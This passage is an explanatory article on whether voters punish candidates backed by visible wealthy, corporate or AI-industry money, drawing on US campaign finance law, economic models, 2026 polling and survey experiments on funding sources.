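# Public backlash against visibly wealth-driven political influence

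## Political money and why its source may cost votes

Public backlash against wealth-driven political influence occurs when voters learn that a rich individual, a company or an industry is paying to help a candidate, and turn against the candidate or the donor as a result. Campaign money pays for things that tend to win votes, such as television advertising, mailings and people to knock on doors, but voters who learn where the money came from may like the candidate less. How many votes does the candidate lose this way, and is that ever more than the money won?

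*Big Money Breaks Records, Boosts GOP* (Vandewalker, 2026), an overview for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, described both unprecedented spending and public outrage over corruption in the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 2026. The artificial intelligence industry was among the groups that had built up election funds of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. An AI system might also one day control assets of its own and spend them openly on elections, though this is still largely hypothetical. If voters reacted more strongly against such money than against a billionaire's, their reaction might limit how much political power AI wealth could buy.

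The donor penalty is the support a candidate loses among voters who learn who is funding or backing the candidate. Backlash is broader. It includes the donor penalty, the extra money and turnout that the donor's involvement prompts on the other side, and any harm to the donor, such as a consumer boycott, which can badly hurt a company without changing any votes. Dislike of political money is separate from both, since a voter can detest billionaires' spending and still vote for a candidate backed by a billionaire because party or policy matters more.

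### How the money reaches a campaign

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the civil side of federal campaign finance law. Its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) caps an individual's contributions to a candidate for Congress at $3,500 per election, counting the primary and the general election separately. Corporations and labor unions may not give to candidates from their own funds, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC), which pools contributions from people connected with them. Other groups can form PACs too. An individual may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, and an established PAC may give each candidate it supports up to $5,000 per election.

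Large sums enter US elections through independent expenditures, which pay for messages urging people to vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with the campaign. Courts distinguish these from contributions, which go to candidates. As the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains, the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that the government may not cap independent spending, because spending without prearrangement carries less danger of a trade for official favours. In January 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* extended this protection to corporations and unions. Two months later, a federal appeals court reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending does not corrupt, gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. That ruling led to the super PAC, a committee that may raise and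 spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

In practice, the separation between super PACs and candidates is sometimes weak. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) describes how Paul Ryan, then Speaker of the House, and the lobbyist Norm Coleman travelled to Nevada to see the casino owner Sheldon Adelson. They explained how much the Republican House majority needed protecting. Ryan then left the room, Coleman asked for the money, and Adelson gave $30 million. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court loosened the rules for parties further by striking down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. However, the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court relied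 on the limits on contributions to candidates and the disclosure rules as remaining safeguards.

These changes shifted the balance toward the largest donors. Babenko and colleagues calculate that the top 1% of donors supplied an average of 7.4% of campaign money before *Citizens United* and 22.7% in 2018. Super PACs' share of electoral giving rose from 3% in 2009–2010 to 23% in 2017–2018. According to a *New York Times* analysis reported by Common Dreams, 300 billionaires and their immediate families accounted for about $3 billion, or 19%, of all spending on the 2024 elections. Corporations held back for years after 2010, but Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, counted a record $646 million in corporate political spending on the 2026 midterms, led by cryptocurrency, online betting and large technology companies.

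A voter may not learn from a political advertisement whose money paid for it. Under the rules in the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, an advertisement must name whoever paid for it, and on television the written notice must stay up for at least four seconds and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. But when a super PAC pays, the advertisement names the super PAC rather than its donors, and viewers can learn almost nothing from a name like Citizens for a Stronger Tomorrow (an invented example). The super PAC does report its donors to the FEC, so a journalist or an opposing campaign can look them up and publicize them. A bill before the Senate would require political advertisements to identify the top funders of the outside group behind them, according to Senator Whitehouse's office's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026).

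FEC records do not always reveal who funded election spending. Some nonprofits can spend on elections, or give to super PACs, without publicly naming their donors, and money whose original donors stay undisclosed in this way is called dark money. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2016) explains that a super PAC must report its donors, but the original source of the funds may remain unknown because the reported donor can be another organization. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) shows how common this has become. The four main super PACs working to elect Democrats and Republicans to Congress took $197.7 million from their own affiliated dark money groups between January 2025 and June 2026. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, put the total from such nonprofits across the whole midterm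 campaign at $1.4 billion, more than six times the 2018 level. He named Elon Musk as the largest known donor, at $436 million, but noted that nobody can say for sure who the largest donor was.

### Why a known donor may cost votes

The most carefully worked-out reason is that voters expect the candidate to owe the donor something. *Power-hungry Candidates, Policy Favors, and Pareto Improving Campaign Finance Policy* (Coate, 2003), published in revised form as *Pareto-Improving Campaign Finance Policy* (2004), models this suspicion. Its assumptions are generous to campaign advertising. Advertisements are truthful and convey only that a candidate is qualified for office, and voters reason correctly. Candidates pay for the advertisements with contributions from interest groups, and can raise more by promising policy favours that leave every citizen slightly worse off. Voters never see these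 promises, but they understand how candidates raise money and infer what a candidate who advertises must have promised.

Coate measures the power of advertising by the width of the band of swing voters who switch to a candidate after seeing that candidate's advertisement and nothing from the opponent:

effectiveness = (1 − ρ)(δ − f) / 2β

Here δ is the value of a qualified leader to a voter, f is the harm the voter expects from the promised favours, β is how much the voter cares about ideology, and ρ is the voter's estimate of the chance that a candidate who has not advertised is qualified. The important term is (δ − f), because a voter who learns that a candidate is qualified also learns that the candidate has probably sold favours, and subtracts the harm of those favours from the value of a qualified leader. The more candidates want office, the more favours they promise, and in the limit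 f equals δ, so campaigns still spend the money but their advertisements change no votes.

In Coate's equilibrium, favours can reduce the electoral benefit of advertising to zero but not below it, since a candidate has no reason to buy advertisements that lose votes. Explaining how donor money could lose votes requires another factor. One possibility is the donor's extremism, which *Campaign Advertising and Voter Welfare* (Prat 1999, published in final form in 2002) treats directly. In Prat's model, an interest group knows things about the candidates that voters do not, and backs only a candidate it has reason to think able. A well-funded campaign is therefore evidence of the candidate's ability, but in return for the money the candidate adopts a policy closer to what the group wants. When voters cannot observe that policy, they infer from the advertising that the candidate has "sold out",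 in Prat's phrase. If the group's aims are fairly close to those of the median voter, the evidence of ability outweighs the policy concession and the money helps. Past a certain distance, any deal with the group leaves the candidate worse off. Prat's example is the US tobacco industry, whose money many candidates had made a point of refusing.

The model's main weakness when applied to present-day elections is its assumption that candidates can refuse support. A candidate can return a contribution but not an independent expenditure, and the law forbids the candidate and the spender from coordinating it. A super PAC with an unpopular funder can therefore damage a candidate who never asked for its help, a possibility neither model includes. Voters may also suspect that the winner will remember who paid, even though the courts hold that uncoordinated spending creates no risk of a corrupt bargain.

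Some evidence supports that supposition. Babenko and colleagues matched the votes of members of Congress to survey answers from people in different income brackets. After *Citizens United*, agreement between legislators and the top three brackets rose by 2.1 percentage points, and agreement with the bottom three fell by 4.2. The shift was larger among legislators who drew more of their money from the top 1% of donors. Rich donors may choose politicians who already agree with them, so the researchers looked at cases where a donor's death cut off money for reasons unrelated to the politician's views. They still found a link between donations and voting.

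Houser and Stratmann (2005), in *Selling Favors in the Lab*, tested whether people reason the way Coate's voters do by having 194 participants play an election game for cash. Every voter earned more if the better of two candidates won, but could learn which one was better only by receiving an advertisement. In some rounds the advertisements took nothing from voters, to represent public funding. In others each advertisement bought by the winner took half a point from every voter, to represent favours sold to donors. The better candidate was worth 2.5 points more to each voter than the rival, so five of these advertisements were enough to cancel the advantage.

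With clean money, winning margins grew with more advertising, and the largest was 18 votes after 48 advertisements. With favour-funded money, the expected margin rose to about four votes at 25 advertisements, then fell to two at 50. Most of the lost support came from the candidate's own party. Voters who had received three or more favour-funded advertisements from the better candidate of their own party backed that candidate less than 40% of the time, compared with nearly 100% with clean money. Among voters from the other party, 47% switched after seeing at least one favour-funded advertisement, compared with 95% with clean money.

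This is good evidence that people can make the inference, but weak evidence that they do so in a real election. The participants knew the exact price of each advertisement and had no loyalty to the parties, which were called "triangle" and "circle". Real voters have to guess whether there was a favour, how big it was and who will pay for it. The game also had no donor, only coloured tokens, so it provides no evidence about voters' feelings towards a particular billionaire or industry.

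A known donor may also lose a candidate votes by making the message less believable. Coate assumes this problem away by letting candidates advertise only the truth. Outside the model, people have reason to discount praise from someone with a stake in the outcome. If an advertisement calls a candidate a champion of working families and the viewer learns that an online betting company paid for it, the viewer may conclude that the company is praising the candidate to get something it wants. The payer's identity is then a source cue, meaning information about who is behind a candidate or message that voters use to judge it. On its own, this kind of distrust can at most cancel the advertisement's effect, which wastes the donor's money but leaves the candidate no worse off than before the advertisement.

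Dislike of the donor has no such lower limit. Some voters may think so little of a donor that the donor's approval counts against whoever receives it, even if they expect no favours and believe every word of the advertisement. Prat's tobacco case partly fits this description, since he describes candidates stigmatized by the media and their opponents for taking the money. A candidate suspected of owing favours can promise to vote against the donor's interests and perhaps be believed, but a voter who simply dislikes the donor may not care about the promise. Real voters presumably combine the three reactions, and a fall in support after a disclosure is not enough to identify which one caused it.

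Counter-mobilisation is the donations, volunteering and turnout that a donor's involvement provokes on the other side. For example, an opponent can email supporters that a billionaire is trying to buy the seat, and raise money from people who were never going to vote for the billionaire's candidate. There is no donor penalty, because no voter has changed their mind, but the donor's candidate now faces a better-funded opponent. Counter-mobilisation also needs far less publicity than the donor penalty. A few thousand committed activists who read the campaign finance filings may be enough, even if almost no one else in the district has heard of the donor.

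### When the penalty outweighs the spending

A simple account puts the pieces together. Let S be the amount a donor spends for a candidate. The candidate's net gain, in percentage points of the margin over the opponent, is

net gain = g(S) − v(S)d − m(S)

where g is the number of points won by persuasion; v is visibility, the share of voters who know who is paying, from 0 to 1; d is the number of points the candidate would lose if every voter knew; and m is the number of points the opponent gains from counter-mobilisation. The middle term, v times d, is the donor penalty. The last two terms together are the part of backlash that shows up in votes. Harm to the donor's business or reputation falls outside the formula altogether.

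We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose persuasion is worth the square root of S, with S in millions of dollars, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Suppose visibility is 0.04S, up to a maximum of 1, because bigger campaigns get noticed more. Let d be 5 points, and leave out counter-mobilisation for now.

| Spending (invented) | Points won by persuasion | Visibility | Donor penalty | Net gain |
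|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| $6.25 million | 2.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $16 million | 4.00 | 0.64 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| $25 million | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| $39 million | 6.25 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| $100 million | 10.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The donor's spending helps the candidate at first, and the net gain peaks at 1.25 points when the donor has spent $6.25 million. After that, each additional dollar loses more votes through notoriety than it wins through persuasion. At $25 million, every voter knows about the spending, and the candidate does no better than they would have with no help. A donor who looked only at this part of the curve would conclude that big spending is self-defeating.

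The net gain then starts to rise again. Once everybody knows who is paying, visibility has reached its maximum of 1, so the penalty stays at 5 points however much more the donor spends, while persuasion keeps growing. At about $39 million the net gain is back to its earlier peak, and at $100 million it is 5 points. In this example, the penalty therefore limits what rich donors can gain for a candidate, unless they are rich enough to spend more than about $39 million.

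The outcome of the race also doesn't show whether the money helped or hurt the candidate on balance. A candidate who would have lost by three points without a billionaire's money, and who gains a net 1.25 points from it, still loses by 1.75. Reporters may well write that voters rejected the billionaire's candidate, even though the money narrowed the defeat.

With d fixed, a donor penalty can hold back a very large spender in only two ways. First, persuasion may level off below the penalty. Coate's model has a version of this: advertising reaches a share S/(S + α) of the public, where α is a constant, and that share can approach the whole electorate but never pass it. If advertising can win at most four points in a given race, a donor whom everybody knows and who loses the candidate five points leaves the candidate behind at any budget. Second, counter-mobilisation may keep growing. If the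 opponent in the example also gains 0.05 points for every million the donor spends, the early peak shrinks to 1 point, at $4 million. After $25 million the donor can at best break even, at $100 million, and beyond that the candidate falls further behind. For counter-mobilisation to have this effect, the opponent's gains must keep pace with whatever persuasion is still adding.

The assumption that d stays fixed is questionable. Voters may react more harshly to learning that a donor spent $100 million than $1 million. Coate raises the possibility that heavy advertising would itself suggest that a candidate had promised more, and the falling margins in Houser and Stratmann's game are consistent with this. If d grows with S, the penalty can keep rising after visibility has reached its limit, and the upturn in the table comes later or not at all.

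Hiding the source lowers v. If the donor routes the money through a nonprofit and voters find out half as fast, visibility is 0.02S. The peak net gain doubles to 2.5 points and occurs at $25 million, where open spending produced no net gain. The net gain then dips to about 2.1 points at $50 million, when every voter knows the source, and rises again with further spending. If visibility grows at a quarter of its original rate, the dip disappears. If nobody ever finds out, the donor keeps the full value of persuasion, which is 5 points at $25 million. Halving d would have the same effect as halving v, so a donor whom voters strongly dislike can gain as much from hiding the source as from becoming more popular, and hiding it is probably easier.

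Real donors do conceal themselves, but a reporter may uncover the source a week before the vote. In the example, exposure at $25 million cuts the net gain from 5 points to zero, the same as if the donor had spent openly, so hiding can only help. Hiding can backfire, however, if voters punish the secrecy as well as the donor. If exposure raised d from 5 to 8, a donor found out at $25 million would leave the candidate three points worse off than with no spending at all, and hiding would help on average only if the chance of exposure were below five in eight.

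## What people say in polls about billionaires, donors and AI money

Most Americans think the rich have too much say in politics. In *Billionaires* (2026), a web survey of 1,097 adult citizens run from March 9 to 14, YouGov asked, "Do you think the rich have too much political power in the U.S.?" Of those who answered, 77% said yes, 11% said no and 12% weren't sure. Majorities of Democrats (94%), independents (78%) and Republicans (60%) said yes. In an early January poll (YouGov, 2026), 80% had said yes, a difference small enough to be sampling error.

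Polls provide plenty of evidence that people dislike the political influence of the wealthy, some about how many voters know who is paying, and very little about the donor penalty.

### Money and billionaires in politics

Politico and Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,035 US adults online from April 11 to 14, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In *Poll*, Wiederkehr (2026) reported that 72% agreed with the statement "There is too much money in American politics" and 5% disagreed. According to Common Dreams, 80% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 77% of those who voted for Donald Trump agreed. Harris and Trump voters differed more over billionaires, whom 75% and 55% respectively considered too influential. Among all respondents, 53% regarded special interest spending as corruption that the law should restrict rather than as free speech.

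The wording of a question can change the apparent level of public anger by more than 20 points. In the same survey, 67% said there was too much special interest money in politics, but only 41% said that special interest groups had too much influence, while 23% thought the groups had the right amount and 12% thought they had too little. Perhaps people mind the money more than the groups that spend it, or perhaps the two questions offered different answer choices.

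Respondents also believed that money helps candidates win. According to Wiederkehr, 39% said money can buy election results outright and another 34% said it can influence them. More people thought elections are won by the candidate with the most money than by the one with the most popular positions. If they are right, donors' money gains a candidate more votes than it loses.

When polls list groups that might have too much power, respondents also put the wealthy near the top. Navigator Research surveyed about 1,000 registered voters from April 23 to 27 for its *Navigator Update* (2026), asking them to pick the groups they most worried had too much influence on US politics. Billionaire CEOs came first at 52%, followed by wealthy donors at 41% and large corporations at 38%. For *Power of Groups* (2026), YouGov asked 2,170 adult citizens in May about the power of 40 groups. According to YouGov's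 *How much power do billionaires and workers have*, 62% wanted billionaires to have less power, a higher share than for any other group.

The Brennan Center's *Corruption Survey Toplines* (2026) are more useful for understanding the donor penalty because they measure blame for donors and politicians separately. The Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, asked 2,000 respondents to choose the main causes of corruption in elected officials and let them pick as many as they liked. Sixty-four percent chose campaign contributions from billionaires, but 79% chose officials' own pursuit of financial gain. Voters who blame the politician at least as much as the donor have a reason to punish the candidate, who, unlike the donor, is on the ballot.

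### How far the dislike depends on the billionaire

People who distrust billionaires as a class can still like particular ones. In YouGov's March survey, 50% had a favourable opinion of the investor Warren Buffett and 25% an unfavourable one. For Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, the figures were 24% and 61%, and for Elon Musk 37% and 53%. In the same survey, 45% agreed that a fair society would have no billionaires and 41% disagreed.

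Many people have no opinion of some of the best-known political donors. George Soros has funded liberal causes for decades and Charles Koch has funded conservative ones, yet 42% of respondents couldn't rate Soros and 53% couldn't rate Koch. Campaigns that name such a donor in an attack ad may therefore have to explain who the donor is and why voters should object.

In *Billionaire Superstar* (2024), Perez-Truglia and Yusof tested four ways of portraying billionaires in a survey experiment with 9,013 Americans. They randomly assigned each person one of five billionaires: Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates or Michael Bloomberg. Some respondents then received information about their billionaire, while a control group received none. Everyone then chose a federal tax rate for income above $10 million a year. The control group chose 42.5% on average, compared with the actual top rate of 37%.

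| Portrayal | What respondents learned | Change in preferred tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luxury | The look and price of one of the billionaire's homes | +2.0 points |
| Luck | How factors other than honest hard work helped make the fortune | About zero |
| Earnings | The billionaire's income beside an average American's | +1.9 points |
| Low taxes | Billionaires pay an average rate of 16%, typical Americans 21% | −3.9 points |

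The researchers had also asked 81 experts, mostly professors, to predict the results. The experts expected every portrayal to raise the preferred rate, by about 5 to 10 points on average. The two increases that did occur were much smaller, and the effect of the earnings information had vanished when the researchers surveyed people again a month later. Learning that billionaires pay low taxes made respondents more likely to call those taxes unfairly low, yet they chose a lower rate than the control group did. Perez-Truglia and Yusof suggest that people are reluctant to choose a rate far above what they think the current one is, so those who learned that the current rate was low chose a lower one.

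In the luck experiment, respondents who learned how much luck had contributed to a fortune admired its owner much less, but they didn't want to tax the owner any more. A campaign that tells voters about a donor's fortune might likewise make them angry without changing how they vote, although the experiment measured support for taxes and did not involve candidates.

The results also didn't depend on any one of the five billionaires. Dislike of billionaires therefore seems to be partly general and partly dependent on what people have just heard. The most effective portrayal was a picture of a house. Perez-Truglia and Yusof think people relate to images more easily than to statistics.

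### What people think of AI

Many people dislike AI itself as well as the political money from AI companies and their investors. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. ABC conducted the poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. While 17% called AI extremely bad for society, only 2% called it extremely good. Democrats were the most negative, with 63% calling it bad. Republicans were almost evenly split, with 51% saying good and 47% bad, so a Republican candidate may have less to fear from AI-industry money than a Democrat does.

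Other questions drew milder answers. When ABC asked respondents about AI's effect on themselves rather than on society, 50% said it was good and 49% said it was bad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reported that only 39% of 1,320 adult citizens, surveyed in June and July, expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. ABC's two answers add up to 99%, so its respondents evidently had to choose between good and bad. If Annenberg's question offered a middle option, that would explain much of the difference.

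The share of people who think AI is developing too fast was 44% in Politico's April survey and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll, covered by Bull (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Opinion may well have hardened over those six months, but different pollsters asked the two questions, so the comparison also calls for caution. Annenberg found the clearest change. It asked the same question twice, and opposition to a data centre near the respondent's home rose 12 points in four months, to 61%.

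In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of respondents thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. An NBC News poll found AI less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

Still, voters can dislike AI without considering it when they choose a member of Congress. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last among 13 issues voters cared about in a poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was commissioned by an organization that had just been launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. He had reason to want AI to rank higher, so the finding is more believable than most results from politically sponsored polls. AI's low ranking doesn't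 rule out a donor penalty, because voters may care about who is buying influence even when they don't care much about the industry. But it does mean that AI's unpopularity alone is a poor guide to how many votes a candidate would lose.

### Polls that match candidates by their backers

Politico's April survey came closer to asking about votes by giving respondents hypothetical contests between candidates with different backers. In one, a campaign group that wanted looser rules on AI supported one candidate, and a group that wanted stricter rules on AI and technology companies supported the other. Respondents were much less likely to choose the candidate whose backers wanted looser rules, according to Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). They also favoured a group that promoted environmental protection and climate action. Politico suggested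 that public scepticism could turn into a backlash if Americans grew fed up with the AI and crypto industries' spending.

But the two AI groups also wanted different policies, and respondents had opinions about those too. If two-thirds of the public wanted stricter AI rules and nobody cared who funded a candidate, the candidate whose backers wanted stricter rules would win by two to one without any donor penalty. This is plausible, since two-thirds of Politico's respondents wanted lawmakers either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for the industry.

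A second problem is that AI companies and investors fund groups on both sides of this question. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, favours light regulation and gets money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action supports stronger safeguards and gets at least some of its money from the AI company Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. (Despite the name, it is not Politico's pollster.) A respondent who picked the candidate whose backers wanted stricter rules could therefore have been picking one with AI-industry money.

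To isolate the donor's effect, a pollster would have to keep the candidate's policy the same and change only the source of the money. In an experiment with a hypothetical candidate, half the respondents might read that a candidate who wants looser AI rules has the support of an AI company, and the other half that the same candidate relies on small donors.

Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (October 2026) reported a poll in which AI money fared worse than money from AIPAC, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group. That could reflect a special dislike of AI companies as donors, but voters' views on AI regulation and Israel will also affect the comparison unless the questions deal with them separately. The poll's sponsor also matters, because groups on both sides of the AI debate publish polls to influence candidates.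 Even a fair comparison would only show which of the two donors voters like less, and taking AI money might still lose a candidate almost no votes.

### How many voters know who is paying

Few voters had heard of these groups. In Politico's survey, 9% recognised Leading the Future, which had raised more than $75 million since its launch the previous August. Only 3% recognised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, even though one of its affiliates had spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. 48% had heard of the National Rifle Association and 36% of the Planned Parenthood Action Fund. When Politico asked which groups were spending the most on the midterms, 29% wrongly named the oil and gas industry, the most common answer.

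At 9% visibility, the 5-point donor penalty in the earlier invented example would shrink to 0.45 points, which even a modest advertising campaign might win back.

However, name recognition may overstate a group's visibility, because someone who has heard of Leading the Future may not know which candidates it supports or who funds it. It may also understate visibility in the places that matter, since Politico's April poll was national and a super PAC spends most of its money in a few contests. A voter in one of those districts might react to an opponent's advertisement about "AI billionaires" without ever learning the committee's name. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, recommended roughly this strategy to his party, telling Politico that its "best approach is to make their spending an issue."

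### Why "less likely to vote for" exaggerates the loss

Pollsters often try to measure a donor penalty by asking people whether a donor's support would make them more or less likely to vote for a candidate. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, trace this kind of question to a 1954 survey about politicians who had the support of Senator Joseph McCarthy. They also found nearly 200 questions about changed attitudes in US polls from 2017 and 2018, including 33 about endorsements and other people's support.

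These questions are hard to answer honestly, even for people who try, because they have to work out how they feel about the candidate, imagine how they would feel without the new information, and compare the two. Many report whether they like the candidate instead. In 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock think these people meant that they supported Moore anyway.

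Graham and Coppock ran ten experiments to find out how misleading such answers are. In each, they gave a piece of information to one random group of respondents and withheld it from another, then compared the two groups' attitudes to measure the information's real average effect. Another random group received the information and answered the usual "more or less" question. They analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, and in 12 of the resulting 20 comparisons, the answers pointed in the opposite direction from the real effect.

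One experiment concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, but their actual support barely changed, since most of them had none to withdraw. Most Republicans said the accusation made no difference to them, but Republicans' support fell by two points on a seven-point scale.

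A question about a donor can mislead in the same way. Democrats may say that a billionaire's money makes them less likely to vote for a Republican they would never have voted for. Every respondent also learns about the donor from the question, while no real campaign reaches every voter. The question usually omits the opponent, the candidate's party and other issues, any of which may matter more to the voter than the money.

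An example with invented numbers shows how large the exaggeration could be. Out of 1,000 voters, 450 support a candidate, 450 never would and 100 are undecided. A pollster tells all of them that an AI billionaire is funding the candidate, and 600 say this makes them less likely to vote for the candidate: 430 opponents, 50 undecided voters and 120 supporters. A headline could truthfully report that AI money puts off 60% of voters. But if only 20 of those 120 supporters would stay at home on election day, and the undecided voters split evenly, the candidate loses about two points if everyone knows about the donor and less than 0.2 points if only 9% do.

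Graham and Coppock recommend asking people how much they support the candidate now, and then how much they would have supported the candidate without the information. In their experiments, this method got the direction of the effect wrong in only 3 of the 20 comparisons, and those three estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method still relies on people's guesses about themselves, which were sometimes far from accurate. For a donor most voters have never heard of, Graham and Coppock's advice points to an experiment in which only some respondents learn about the money.

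## Experiments that tell voters who funds a candidate

Researchers usually invent the candidate in these experiments so that they can vary the source of the money and keep everything else the same. Dowling and Miller (2017) did this twice in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations*. For the second experiment, in early 2012, they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short tasks for small payments, and analysed answers from 1,463 of them. Each person read a brief profile of a man running for an open seat in Congress as either a Democrat or a Republican. He presented himself as an outsider who could change Washington and had raised about $1.3 million.

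The next sentence of the profile varied at random. One group read that $700,000 of the money came from interest groups, another that it came from individual citizens, and a third that it came from the candidate himself. A fourth group read that he relied on a mixture of all three, and a control group read nothing about his sources. Everyone then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely).

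Dowling and Miller's *Supplementary Material for Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Candidate Funding Sources* gives the candidate's average ratings on a seven-point scale. He averaged 0.18 when respondents knew nothing about his funding and −0.27 when it came from interest groups, a drop of 0.45. Money from individuals raised his average to 0.32, and a mixture of sources lowered it to 0.11, but both of these differences could easily be due to chance. Candidates therefore seem to lose more by depending on interest groups than they gain by having individual donors.

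Respondents also rated the candidate on seven-point scales. When his money came from interest groups, they agreed 0.83 points more strongly that he would focus on serving special interests, but their ratings of his experience and his chances of winning hardly changed. This looks like the suspicion in Coate's model, since people thought the candidate owed somebody a favour but didn't think he was any less able.

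The candidate called himself an outsider in the profile, so taking interest-group money may have made him look like a hypocrite. Dowling and Miller tested this in 2014 with another 811 people, half of whom read a profile without the outsider sentence. The gap between interest-group money and individual donations tended to be smaller without that sentence, but the differences were not statistically significant.

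### Refusing money from PACs

Candidates cannot stop a super PAC from spending, but they can refuse contributions from ordinary PACs and tell voters so. In *Do candidates benefit from rejecting PAC contributions?*, Jenkins and Landgrave (2021) tested how voters respond to this with an experiment in the 2020 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey. Respondents were more willing to vote for, donate to and trust a candidate who rejected PAC money. Republicans and Democrats both penalised candidates who accepted the money, although Jenkins and Landgrave had expected the respondent's party to matter.

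Who funds a candidate may matter a lot to voters. In a related paper by Landgrave and Aubree Hardesty, described in CU Boulder's *Voters' dislike of PAC donations cuts across political lines* (2025), respondents gave a candidate's stance on PAC money about as much weight as the candidate's stance on gun control. Landgrave thinks a Republican could win a primary by keeping the party's usual policies and refusing corporate money. But 43 of the 44 candidates who refused PAC money in the 2020 elections were Democrats.

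Landgrave's preliminary work on labor unions suggests that respondents object to corporations more than to PACs as such. Americans seem comfortable with union PACs, and he was surprised that Republicans do too. He suspects that people see unions as run from the bottom up. If that is right, respondents in these experiments partly take "PAC" to mean corporate influence, and a PAC with a different kind of backer might do a candidate little harm.

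According to NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026), an analysis by the progressive think tank Data for Progress similarly concluded that Democrats who take corporate PAC money "perform significantly worse" against a Republican than Democrats who reject it. As a progressive organisation, Data for Progress has its own reasons to want Democrats to refuse corporate money. One House Democrat told NOTUS that the need to meet individual donors now determined which committee hearings and meetings the member could attend.

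Refusing PAC money also leaves a candidate with less to spend. CU Boulder cites earlier research by one of Landgrave's co-authors, which found that extra small donations often replace 70 to 80% of what the candidate gives up. At that rate, a candidate who turned down $1 million would be $200,000 to $300,000 short. Landgrave doubts that small donors could replace as much if every candidate refused PAC money.

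Some candidates may gain almost nothing by refusing PAC money. In *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, Dudley and Neff (2025) showed 1,666 Mechanical Turk workers a profile of a candidate in their own party's presidential primary, with a photograph, a biography, plans for office and a list of funding sources. The PAC line on that list read $9,446,128 for half the respondents and "Refused PAC Funds" for the other half. The photograph showed a Black man, a White man, a Black woman or a White woman.

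Respondents rated, from −3 to +3, how much they agreed with six statements, such as that the candidate was ethical, appeared corrupt, or cared more about donors than voters. Refusing PAC money improved the average ratings on all six, but often only slightly. Respondents considered even the PAC-funded candidates ethical and competent. The average changed sign on only one statement, that the candidate cared more about donors than voters. Respondents slightly agreed if the candidate took PAC money and disagreed if the candidate refused it.

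Refusing PAC money improved the White woman's scores on all six ratings and the White man's on five. It improved none of the Black woman's, and it helped the Black man mainly by making him seem less attached to donors. Among candidates who took PAC money, the Black candidates did better than the White candidates on several ratings, so they had less to gain by refusing it. Dudley and Neff suggest that voters may see PAC money as a sign of legitimacy in a Black candidate, or may not associate Black politicians with a long history of corporate influence. They advise Black candidates not to copy a strategy that researchers had tested without considering race.

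I would be a mistake to put all of this down to race, though.

Dudley and Neff used one photograph for each combination of race and gender, so respondents may have been reacting to the particular person in the picture. They also did not ask whether respondents would vote for the candidate, and candidates who are rated more ethical may not get more votes.

### Donors whom voters cannot identify

Wood (2022), in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, studied how voters react when nobody will disclose who is funding a campaign. Her first experiment, in 2015, showed 504 people a fictional state senate primary. In the scenario, a local political scientist had rated both candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. Julia Johnson's rating matched the respondent's ideology, while Pearl Conley's was 20 points away, usually in the more extreme direction.

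The control group saw only those ratings. The other group also saw grades from nonpartisan transparency advocates. Johnson got a C because independent groups supporting her let their donors stay anonymous. Conley got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required. Respondents then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to vote for each candidate.

The grades lowered Johnson's rating by 9.2 points (95% confidence interval: 5.4 to 13.0) and raised Conley's by 4.2. Johnson lost support even though she had broken no law and other people had chosen to hide their names. This supports the earlier suggestion that outside spending can hurt a candidate who never asked for it.

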